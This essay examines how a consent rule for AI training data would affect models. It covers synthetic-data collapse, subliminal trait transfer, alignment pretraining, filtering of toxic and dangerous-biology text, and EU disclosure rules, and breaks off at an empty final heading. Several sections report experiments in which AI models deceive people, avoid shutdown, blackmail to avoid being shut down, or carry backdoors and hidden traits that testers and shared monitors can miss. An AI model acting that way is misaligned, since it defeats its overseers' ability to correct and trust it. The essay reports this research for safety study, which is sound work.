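Nobody outside the laboratories can say how much of the recent progress in AI came from each of these sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes the growing role of post-training but does not break down the contributions further. Individual effects can be large. In its January 2025 report on the R1 models, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised a base model's score on AIME, an American maths competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. The gain from data is sometimes smaller. Adding synthetic maths problems to the fine-tuning of Phi-4's reasoning version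 improved its AIME results by 3–10%.

Both gains came on top of pretraining on trillions of tokens, many of them from the web. DeepSeek pretrained its base model on nearly 15 trillion. The gains show how much a developer can add to an extensively pretrained model, but they are little evidence of what the same training would do for a model pretrained only on Comma's data.

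## Experiments on what models inherit from synthetic data

A student model trained on a teacher model's text can take on more than the facts and skills its developers wanted. It may lose knowledge that seldom appears in that text, pick up preferences that are not stated in it, or behave better because it includes descriptions of good behaviour. Researchers have tested all of these effects, mostly on models far smaller than today's best.

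### How rare cases disappear

Suppose people have written 1,000 documents, one of them about a rare disease. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, each with a one in 1,000 chance of covering the disease. The chance that none of them does is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on the new documents never encounters the disease and can't write about it.

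Sometimes a generation happens to include two or three documents on the disease, which delays the loss. Even so, the chance that the disease has disappeared from the data is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A subject that started with 50 documents would almost certainly survive all ten.

This is the simplest form of model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* as a degenerative process across generations of models. Rare cases disappear early, and later the output loses most of its variety and barely resembles the original data. Real models also make mistakes when they learn, and these can build up in the same way.

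Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned another model on that dataset and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original articles, later models still learned part of the task but did worse, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text). When they mixed in a random 10% of the originals in each round, performance fell only slightly. But they also trained those models for longer, which may explain some of the difference.

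The experiment drew wide attention to model collapse, but its design made collapse more likely. The model was tiny, and the team generated text with a method that prefers likely wordings, so rare ones disappear sooner. In the harsher condition, each synthetic dataset replaced all earlier data, which few developers would do on purpose.

### Keeping the human text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They pretrained successive models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous ones, later models got steadily worse at predicting the originals. When the team added the new stories to all the earlier ones, later models did as well as earlier models or better. The larger dataset wasn't the reason, because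 when the team replaced the originals with ever larger synthetic datasets, models still deteriorated, though more slowly.

Their analysis of a much simpler kind of model explains the difference. Count the error that one generation adds as 1:

- If new data replaces old, the total error grows as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, without limit.
- If the developer discards the old data but makes each synthetic dataset larger than the last, the total grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is slower but still has no limit.
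- If the developer keeps everything, the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds about 1.64.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so even the "real" data in this experiment was synthetic. Image generators trained on accumulating data also got slightly worse with each generation. Still, the main result agrees with other theoretical work. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a statistical model to show that collapse is unavoidable when training on synthetic data alone, but avoidable if the amount of synthetic data stays below a limit.

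Synthetic text can make a model worse even without causing collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulating too much of it produces a worse model than training on human data alone. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion can cause collapse. Some of this disagreement is about how to define collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that keeps growing, while other researchers also count a lasting loss of quality.

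*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, reports the largest test of a single generation. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web pages, reworded web pages and textbook-style chapters that a model wrote from scratch.

| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
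| All reworded | No faster |
| One third reworded, two thirds web | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in long training runs |
| All textbook-style | Notably worse |
| Two thirds textbook-style, one third web | Worse |
| One third textbook-style, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

Kang and colleagues found that the best share of reworded text settled at around 30%. This is good evidence against the view that any synthetic text harms a model. However, the web pages were unfiltered, so rewording may have helped partly by cleaning them up. The study measured how well the models predicted text, but did not test how they behaved or study a second generation of models.

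They also found that a teacher with 8 billion parameters produced better reworded text than one with 3 billion, but that increasing the size to 70 billion gave no further improvement. Comma has 7 billion parameters, which is close to the size that worked best.

### Which condition a consent rule resembles

A developer under a consent rule could keep its licensed and open text in every generation's training data. This would resemble the condition in which Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided collapse, but the share of human text would be much smaller than in the mixtures that worked best for Kang and colleagues. If a developer added enough synthetic text to the 2 trillion tokens of Common Corpus to reach 36 trillion, Common Corpus would make up under 6% of the total. Training on it four times, with the total still at 36 trillion, would raise its share to 22%.

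The number of generations would depend on whether drafters also require permission for the teacher model's training data. If they let developers use today's strong models as teachers, a student would be only a generation or two removed from human text. If the teacher's data must also be permitted, developers might need a long chain in which each student becomes the next teacher. Rare cases could disappear along that chain, so the stricter rule would carry the greater risk of model collapse.

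Keeping human text in the training data also preserves only the information in that text. The developer can keep the document about the rare disease in every generation's training data if its owner licensed it, but not if the owner refused, because then it was never in the collection.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student can inherit a teacher's preference from data that never mentions it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

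1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and, for some animals, in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues ran their own tests with wolves. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning, and in up to 50.4% when they trained and tested the student with Qwen's standard system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The share reached 97.9% with a system prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT.

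Cloud and colleagues saw this transfer of preferences only when the teacher and student shared a starting model or were closely matched in behaviour. Their explanation is that the instruction or training that gives a teacher its preference slightly changes how it computes everything, including numbers. A student that starts with the same connection strengths can imitate those numbers most easily by changing in the same direction as the teacher, so it acquires the preference too. A model with different connection strengths would have to make different adjustments to imitate the numbers.

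Later experiments show that a shared starting model matters a great deal but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models that differ in known ways. They trained control students on numbers from an unmodified teacher, then counted how many students of a modified teacher preferred that teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control did.

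| Teacher and student (160 million parameters unless noted) | Students above every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (various sizes) | 14% | 2.5 |

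Transfer between different models was mostly weak, though one student model in the fourth row gained 61 points. In a second family of models, sharing initial weights made little difference unless the training text also matched.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the student's weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and, for reasons not yet known, essentially none in Ministral, a small French model.

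### From numbers to ordinary text

The original experiment is a poor guide to what would happen in pretraining, because developers don't pretrain models on random numbers and a new student, trained from scratch, doesn't share a starting model with its teacher.

Studies with ordinary text are more relevant. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports earlier work in which preferences passed between different models when the questions given to the teacher covered a broad range of subjects. Synthetic pretraining data is similarly broad. Researchers had filtered the text for mentions of the preference, but prose can carry far more associations and habits of style than numbers can, and a filter would miss these.

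Skills can transfer too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher model that learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, then answered ordinary questions and requests. A student that started from the same model and trained on those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. More worryingly, the paper also reports the transfer of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present.

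A preference can also last for several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen models a preference for owls, then passed it on ten times, each time fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on numbers generated by the previous model. The first teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in their students and 21.1% in the tenth generation. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The team chose two of its three teachers because most of their output passed the study's filter, so these rates may not be typical.

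When Vo and colleagues removed Qwen's standard system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the shift towards owls. Nief and colleagues saw a similar drop with wolves, from 50.4% to 12.9% without the system prompt. A tester using the wrong prompt could therefore pass a model that still has the trait.

### If many developers share a few teachers

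Few models would qualify as teachers under a strict rule on data lineage, so most developers would train on text from the same ones, and a fault in any of them could reach many products at once. Developers already rely on popular open models such as Qwen for synthetic data, but the rule would leave them fewer alternatives.

A reviewer could find some shared faults, such as a wrong drug dosage, in the synthetic text. Subliminal traits are harder to catch because each sentence or number can look harmless on its own. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher had used each number, so no single sequence contained anything for a reviewer to find. In their Pythia models, this still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer.

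The list of permitted teachers might also serve as the list of permitted starting models. A small company would probably download an approved model and fine-tune it on its own output, since this is much cheaper than pretraining. The student and teacher would then share a starting model, which is the condition in which traits transfer most strongly.

Shared faults would also weaken the common safeguard of using one model to grade or monitor another. If both models learned from the same teacher, the monitor might miss the same errors that the first model makes. This is a reasonable inference, but no experiment has yet traced a harmful trait from one teacher into several companies' products, and most of the evidence concerns models' preferences for particular animals.

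Some defences against subliminal transfer are promising. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal transfer in eight new kinds of task and describes a method that detects and prevents it without harming performance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from changes in a student's connection strengths, without access to the training data. An inspector could use that approach when a developer has lost or withheld the synthetic text. Testers should also look for traits related to the teacher's known one, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can pick those up instead.

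### Teaching good conduct with synthetic documents

Researchers can also use a teacher model's influence deliberately. Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including stories in which it deceives or overpowers people. Some researchers suspect that models learn from this text how an AI is expected to behave, and have tried adding documents in which AI behaves well.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. For some models, they added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. These included news articles, research papers and science fiction. They then asked the models to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding a shutdown.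 The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training data | Questions that matched the documents | Questions with no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 45% | 40% |
| With documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The improvement on questions with no matching documents suggests that the models learned more than a set of answers. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the web-only model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model also trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The gap had narrowed only from 36 points to 25. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit.

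The documents reduced average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 points, with larger losses on some tests. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is much simpler than real work. Their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading laboratories now use.

OpenAI tested that gap in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. It added 340 million tokens of the same documents during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training, to a model about the size of o4-mini. It then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, without any safety training. The documents still made some difference on the two-option questions. On more realistic tests of conversation and independent work, models trained on documents about good AI mostly behaved like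 those trained on documents about bad AI. In a few cases the documents about misaligned AI led to better behavior, perhaps because they drew the model's attention to the subject.

Anthropic got a better result with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AI and on text about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In a fictional test where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the improvement from documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning.

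The two companies' results may not conflict, because their training differed in two ways. Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's targeted technical skills. Anthropic's documents also explained the reasons for good conduct and described Claude's character at length. Either difference could account for Anthropic's better result, and nobody has varied them separately. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which description of good behaviour they were trained on beforehand. This supports the idea that the documents affect what a model learns from later training.

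Later training can also easily override what a model learned from the documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers that follow a fair-minded charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing only 164 of the examples to favour saving money reduced that to 13%.

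In conversation, the model whose behaviour had changed still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the problem. The setting is artificial and the team usually ran each condition only once, but real post-training data surely contains many mixed signals.

Developers could still use this technique under a consent rule because it needs little text. Anthropic's stories about psychologically healthy AI totaled roughly 30 million tokens. At $100 an hour and 30 words a minute, people could write that much for about $1.25 million, so even a developer with no permitted teacher model could afford it. But human writers would take longer, and Anthropic benefited from revising its data many times.

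### When synthetic text is a hazard and when it is a tool

Cofone and colleagues argue that synthetic data is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Bad assumptions can make even data based on real records unreliable. Most of the assumptions in synthetic prose come from the teacher model, so it matters who chooses that model and why.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 to write example conversations about ethical dilemmas, partly because the stronger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misaligned behaviour. A developer under a strict consent rule would first have to rule out models on legal grounds, and might have no well-behaved candidate left. Testing the teacher model would not be enough, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similarly strong preferences passed them on to very different degrees, depending on where the preference had appeared in their training documents.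 A developer therefore also needs to know what the teacher was trained on, and a strict lineage rule would help by requiring a record of it.

The amount of human text matters most when synthetic text replaces a large part of pretraining. A few hundred million synthetic tokens about good conduct displace almost nothing. If 34 trillion synthetic tokens replaced missing web pages, however, the student model would get most of its knowledge from the teacher model, along with the teacher's gaps and habits. This would matter even more if the student then generated training data for another model.

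When Anthropic had a model rewrite its example answers to fit the constitution, student models trained on them misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% without that step. To catch hidden traits, a developer also has to test the student with several system prompts and on realistic tasks. The developer then has to compare it with a control student taught by an unmodified teacher.

Synthetic text is therefore a useful safety tool when a developer adds a small amount for a known purpose, chooses the teacher model for its behavior, and tests the result. It is most hazardous when it replaces human text in bulk and the teacher was chosen because it was the only one allowed. A consent rule would give developers more reason to use synthetic text in the hazardous way without requiring any of these tests.

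## The human text a consent rule leaves out, and its effect on behaviour

Developers under a consent rule would use synthetic text in place of human text they had no permission to use. The human text they could still use differs from the web in kind as well as amount. Much of it is old, and most of the rest is official documents, scientific writing or code.

The published evidence on how a consent rule would change a model's behaviour is mostly indirect, so the effect has to be inferred from the make-up of the training text and from experiments on other models. Kandpal and colleagues compared Comma with its rivals on knowledge, common sense and programming, and Langlais and colleagues tested their models on grammar and common sense. Neither group tested behaviour such as insulting people or helping with dangerous requests.

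### What the permitted text consists of

Common Corpus, the 2-trillion-token collection, has the following make-up.

| Type of text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Books and newspapers, mostly old | 886 | 44% |
| Government, legal and financial documents | 407 | 20% |
| Program code | 283 | 14% |
| Scientific papers and theses | 281 | 14% |
| Wikipedia, StackExchange, video transcripts and similar | 73 | 4% |
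| Facts from Wikidata, written out as sentences | 68 | 3% |

US newspapers published between 1690 and 1963 supply about a tenth of the collection's tokens, and US patent office documents supply another tenth. The collection contains 16 times as much Latin (36 billion tokens) as Chinese.

The books are old because copyright lasts a long time. In the United States, copyright on books of this period generally lasts 95 years from publication, so books from 1930 became free to use only in January 2026. In most other countries, it lasts for a set period after the author's death, commonly 70 years. Libraries often don't know when an author died, so for Spanish, Dutch and several other languages, Langlais and colleagues kept only titles published before 1884. That is nine years before New Zealand became the first country to let women vote in national elections. The Dutch archive material that van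 Oort and colleagues collected for GPT-NL is all at least 100 years old, and much of it is decades older.

Comma's training text is more modern but also has gaps. It contains plenty of conversation, much of it about software. The sources include StackExchange, discussions attached to code on GitHub, and chat logs from users of the Ubuntu operating system going back to 2004. Personal blogs and writing about hobbies are scarce. A developer could pay to add recent books and newspapers, but little of this everyday writing.

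### Old attitudes

Old books and newspapers often express views about race, religion and women that few publishers would print now. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such views appear in about two million passages from 13 of Common Corpus's public-domain collections, in nine languages.

The first tool tried was an existing toxicity classifier, a small model that scores text for offensive content. It had been trained on modern web text and made odd mistakes on old text, giving higher scores to passages with many capital letters or with ordinary words such as "fear" and "army". Lists of banned words also work badly. In one newspaper collection, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another female animal.

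Arnett and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.1 score each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice (about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability). Most passages scored 0 in all five categories. Violence was the most common problem, partly because the model flagged almost any description of a violent event. For each kind of prejudice, generally fewer than 5% of passages scored above 0. No more than 3% of passages received the top score of 3.

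Even a rate of 1% would amount to nearly 9 billion tokens of Common Corpus's books and newspapers. The rates are rough, because the team checked the scoring method against only 15 passages that people had rated. The team did not score modern web text in the same way, so its figures can't show whether old text is more prejudiced than web text.

Llama is too slow to score trillions of tokens, so the team trained a much smaller classifier, Celadon, to imitate its scores. They add up Celadon's five scores for each passage and treat it accordingly:

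- **A total of 3 or less, with no single score of 3:** the passage stays as it is.
- **A total of 4 to 6, or a single score of 3:** Llama writes a content warning to go with the passage.
- **A total of 7 or more:** Llama rewrites the passage to remove the toxic content.

These thresholds are lenient. An editorial that clearly but calmly expresses prejudice against one race scores 2 for race, and would stay in the data unchanged if it scored no points in any other category. An editorial that promotes hatred of a race and calls for violence could score 3 for race and 3 for violence, and stay in the data with a warning.

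The team was this lenient partly to preserve the historical record and partly because public-domain text is scarce. A developer using the whole web can discard every doubtful page and still have enough text. Under a consent rule, developers would have less text to spare, so they might filter less.

A rule that covers the whole data lineage would also bar developers from using Llama 3.1 for the rewriting step, because Meta did not train it only on consented text. A developer would have to find a permitted model that could rewrite the text, or delete the worst passages.

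Celadon matches Llama's scores reasonably well, with accuracy of 70% to 75% after adjusting for how rare the higher scores are. But Arnett and colleagues did not train a language model on the cleaned text, so it is still only a plausible inference that old text makes a model more prejudiced and that cleaning it would help. Comma's developers also filtered their text for toxicity, using classifiers trained on modern online comments. The early trial by Arnett and colleagues suggests that such classifiers would miss or misjudge a good deal in books from before 1929.

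### Does copyright push developers towards biased text?

The legal scholar Levendowski made a broader version of this argument in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018). She argued that copyright encourages developers to use text that is easy to get and legally safe, even when they know it is biased. She included public-domain and Creative Commons-licensed works in this category.

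Her main example is word2vec, a tool Google released in 2013 that represents words as lists of numbers, so a program can work out that Beijing relates to China as Warsaw relates to Poland. In 2016, researchers found that it also related "man" to "computer programmer" as it related "woman" to "homemaker". A search engine built on such a tool might rank male programmers above female ones. Google had trained word2vec on Google News articles, which carried little legal risk because the company had negotiated licences with news agencies after one of them sued. Outside researchers could not see the articles or hope to sign similar deals, so they could not correct the bias in the training data.

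Authors Alliance's *Amanda Levendowski on Fair Use for Fairer AI* (2018) relays a second example, the emails of Enron, an energy company that collapsed after a huge fraud. Developers have trained AI systems on these emails because they are easy to get, but other researchers have used them to study gender bias and power dynamics.

Levendowski proposed relying on fair use so that developers could draw on a wider range of work. In *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), a response to an earlier version of Levendowski's article, Fast Forward Labs found the legal argument persuasive but the benefits overstated. It saw no reason to expect a set of recent textbooks to be less biased than Wikipedia.

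Events since then favour the more modest view. Developers have relied on fair use to train on much of the web, yet van Oort and colleagues still describe bias as one of the biggest issues in language models. Paying for permission doesn't remove bias either, since word2vec was biased even though Google had licences for the articles it was trained on. But Levendowski's diagnosis is sounder than her remedy. A rule that limits developers to text that is cheap and legally safe will favour the people who wrote that text, such as Victorian newspaper editors and patent lawyers.

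Open text at least solves the access problem she complained about. Anyone can download Common Corpus, check it for bias and add to it, which nobody outside Google could do with the Google News articles. If developers met a consent rule through private contracts, outsiders would again be unable to examine the data or add to it.

### Everyday judgement and false claims

The shortage of personal writing may explain Comma's weak scores on questions about everyday scenes and physical tasks. Poor practical sense could be a safety problem in an assistant that tells people how to use a ladder or clean an oven. However, Comma-2T did especially well for its size on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, so the shortage doesn't seem to weaken every kind of everyday judgement.

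The gap may also be fairly cheap to narrow. Comma's training data included a small collection of openly licensed exercises, such as questions with answers. When Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model without them, only its score on HellaSwag, the test of everyday scenes, fell noticeably. If a few exercises can make a difference, paying people to write about ordinary life might give a developer much of the benefit of licensing millions of blogs. Nobody appears to have tried this on a large scale.

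Multiple-choice tests also don't measure how well a model interprets what people write when they are upset. Many teenagers online write "unalive" for "kill" to avoid moderation. The word would rarely appear in parliamentary debates and research papers, so a model trained on them might overlook a user's hint about suicide. This is speculation, and developers could add such language during post-training, but only if they knew it was missing.

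In Fan and colleagues' experiment, respecting opt-outs made a model worse at spotting altered claims. If they are right that newspaper articles help with this, a developer under a consent rule could recover some of the ability by licensing news.

Opt-outs and a consent rule would affect false claims differently. Opt-outs shifted the text slightly from news and science towards personal blogs, so less careful sources made up more of it. A consent rule would remove most of the blogs too, and any rumours in them, but it would leave many outdated claims that were respectable when they were printed. A medical handbook from 1920, for example, predates penicillin and recommends treatments that doctors have long abandoned.

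Common Corpus records each document's date where it is known. A developer could put that date at the top of each document during training, so that the model might learn which claims belong to which period. This would take very little work and would be worth testing before excluding old books from the training data.

### Dangerous knowledge and selection by content

A consent rule probably would not keep dangerous scientific knowledge out of models, because openly licensed text includes many biology papers. A developer who wants to keep such knowledge out has to select text by content.

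O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about potentially dangerous biology from web data before pretraining. Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for a list of specialist terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of documents. In the second stage, a small classifier checked whether the remaining documents were really about the subject. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation that training did.

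The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself.

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. In the ordinary multiple-choice format, they did better than chance but worse than the unfiltered model. The team saw no loss on general tests, including HellaSwag and exam questions on subjects other than biology.

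More importantly, the filtered models resisted retraining, which users of open models can do. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining on relevant scientific papers. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of the best earlier safeguards but made no difference to the filtered models.

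O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms, and that a determined attacker could go further. They expect that finding enough good material would be the harder part. Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing facts. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it well, so a model with a search tool could look up what it hadn't learned in training. No defence they tested withstood retraining and supplied passages together. The models were also small, and a stronger one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

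Permission and content are different grounds for choosing text, as four examples show.

| Text | Usable under a consent rule? | Kept by a filter for dangerous biology? |
|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed paper on making a virus more infectious | Yes | No |
| Copyrighted handbook on the same subject | Only if the owner agrees | No |
| Hobbyist's blog post about bicycle repair | Only if the owner agrees | Yes |
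| Racist editorial from 1890 | Yes | Yes |

Removing 8% of the training text does little for safety unless the filter targets text about dangerous subjects. The robots.txt filter used for Apertus removed about 8% of the English tokens, close to the share of documents that O'Brien and colleagues removed. Yet the smaller Apertus 1.5 scored within about a point of two comparable models on questions about dangerous subjects.

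A developer could use both methods, but both draw on the same limited supply of text. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the missing tokens by repeating a little of the remaining text, while a developer using only open text would already be repeating it many times. A biology filter would probably also remove a larger share of permitted text than of web text, because permitted text contains a much higher proportion of research papers. The developer might then prefer to run the classifier as well, which removes fewer harmless documents but takes more compute. The developer would also have to filter any synthetic text, because a teacher model trained on the dangerous material could reproduce it.

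According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers said in 2025 that they filtered pretraining data for harmful content, but none explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### Why some toxic text may help

Removing bad text seems to help less when the target is rudeness or prejudice than when it is facts. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned web dataset, plus text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They raised the 4chan share in steps from 0% to 25%.

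They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering and DPO. Steering finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies toxic text and pushes the model away from that pattern as it writes. DPO fine-tunes the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for prompts about 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people.

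| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the clean model after every correction, although it had been more toxic before. Its score of 2.6 under strong steering overstates the benefit, because strong steering also damaged its general command of language more than it damaged the clean model's. Weak steering is a fairer comparison because it did little damage to either model, and it left the 4chan model with less than half the toxicity of the clean one. The benefit for steering peaked when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data and shrank at higher proportions.

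Li and colleagues think that a model needs enough examples of toxicity to form a distinct concept of it. If examples are rare, the model's internal representation of toxicity overlaps with those of unrelated ideas, so suppressing toxicity disturbs them too. They found some support for this in a toy model and in measurements of the larger models, though the measured differences were small. The models trained on 4chan were also trained on more text in total. All the models were tiny by current standards, so the 10% figure doesn't show what a frontier developer should do.

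It is unclear whether documents about misbehaving AI are similarly helpful, because the 2026 experiments by Tice and colleagues and by OpenAI produced conflicting results.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis that fits both their results and those of Li and colleagues. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model that never reads them cannot easily recover them. Being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can pick up these tendencies from almost any text, and examples of bad conduct may help it learn what to avoid. The hypothesis suggests filtering strictly for dangerous facts and more lightly for bad conduct.

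A consent rule would keep open-access biology in the training data but remove most modern online abuse, because few posts on sites such as 4chan carry an open licence. A model trained on the permitted text would still encounter plenty of prejudice, but mostly in the language of old newspapers. It is unknown whether that would help it recognise and avoid modern insults.

Arnett and colleagues attach content warnings to mildly toxic passages, which may be a good compromise because the training data keeps the example and includes an explanation of what is wrong with it. Li and colleagues tested a cruder method, labelling each training text as toxic or non-toxic. Asking the model for non-toxic text then cut its toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on the prompts about the 13 groups, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on another set.

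The rule would also change the text about AI in training data. Most novels, film scripts and forum threads about rogue machines are recent and under copyright, so a permitted dataset would contain fewer of them. It would still include plot summaries from Wikipedia and the theory in open-access papers. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and ends with the robots killing almost everyone, is in the public domain. A developer who wanted a model to learn from better examples would still have to choose them for their content.

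## The EU's training-data rules and what consent would do for oversight

To judge whether a developer chose its training text carefully, a regulator has to know what the text was. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish some of this information in summaries. The Act does not require consent, but the first summaries give some idea of what regulators would learn under a consent rule.

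### What Article 53 requires

Article 53 requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of what they trained the model on. Both duties apply even to models that developers give away. Most developers must also keep fuller technical documentation, including where the data came from, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request.

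The summary has to follow a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It covers every stage of training and asks for general information, a list of sources, and the steps taken to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. The detail required depends on the source:

- **Public datasets:** the name of each large one.
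- **Scraped web pages:** the crawlers used, the dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer.
- **Licensed data:** whether the developer has any licences from rightholders, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video.
- **User data:** which of the developer's products it came from.
- **Synthetic data:** the names of the models that generated it. If a model is not on the market, the developer must describe it and, where necessary, its training data.

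Developers do not have to list individual works or say how much data came from each source. For text, the template offers only three size ranges, the largest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". Maynard points out in a blog post that an open model with 3 billion parameters therefore falls in the same range as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025 for new models, while older models have until August 2027. The AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. In June 2026, the European Parliament voted to postpone other parts of the Act, according to its summary *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Article 53 date did not change, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

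The Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mills (2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*) dates them to 1 September and reports that they went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright as well as safety.

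### What the first summaries disclose

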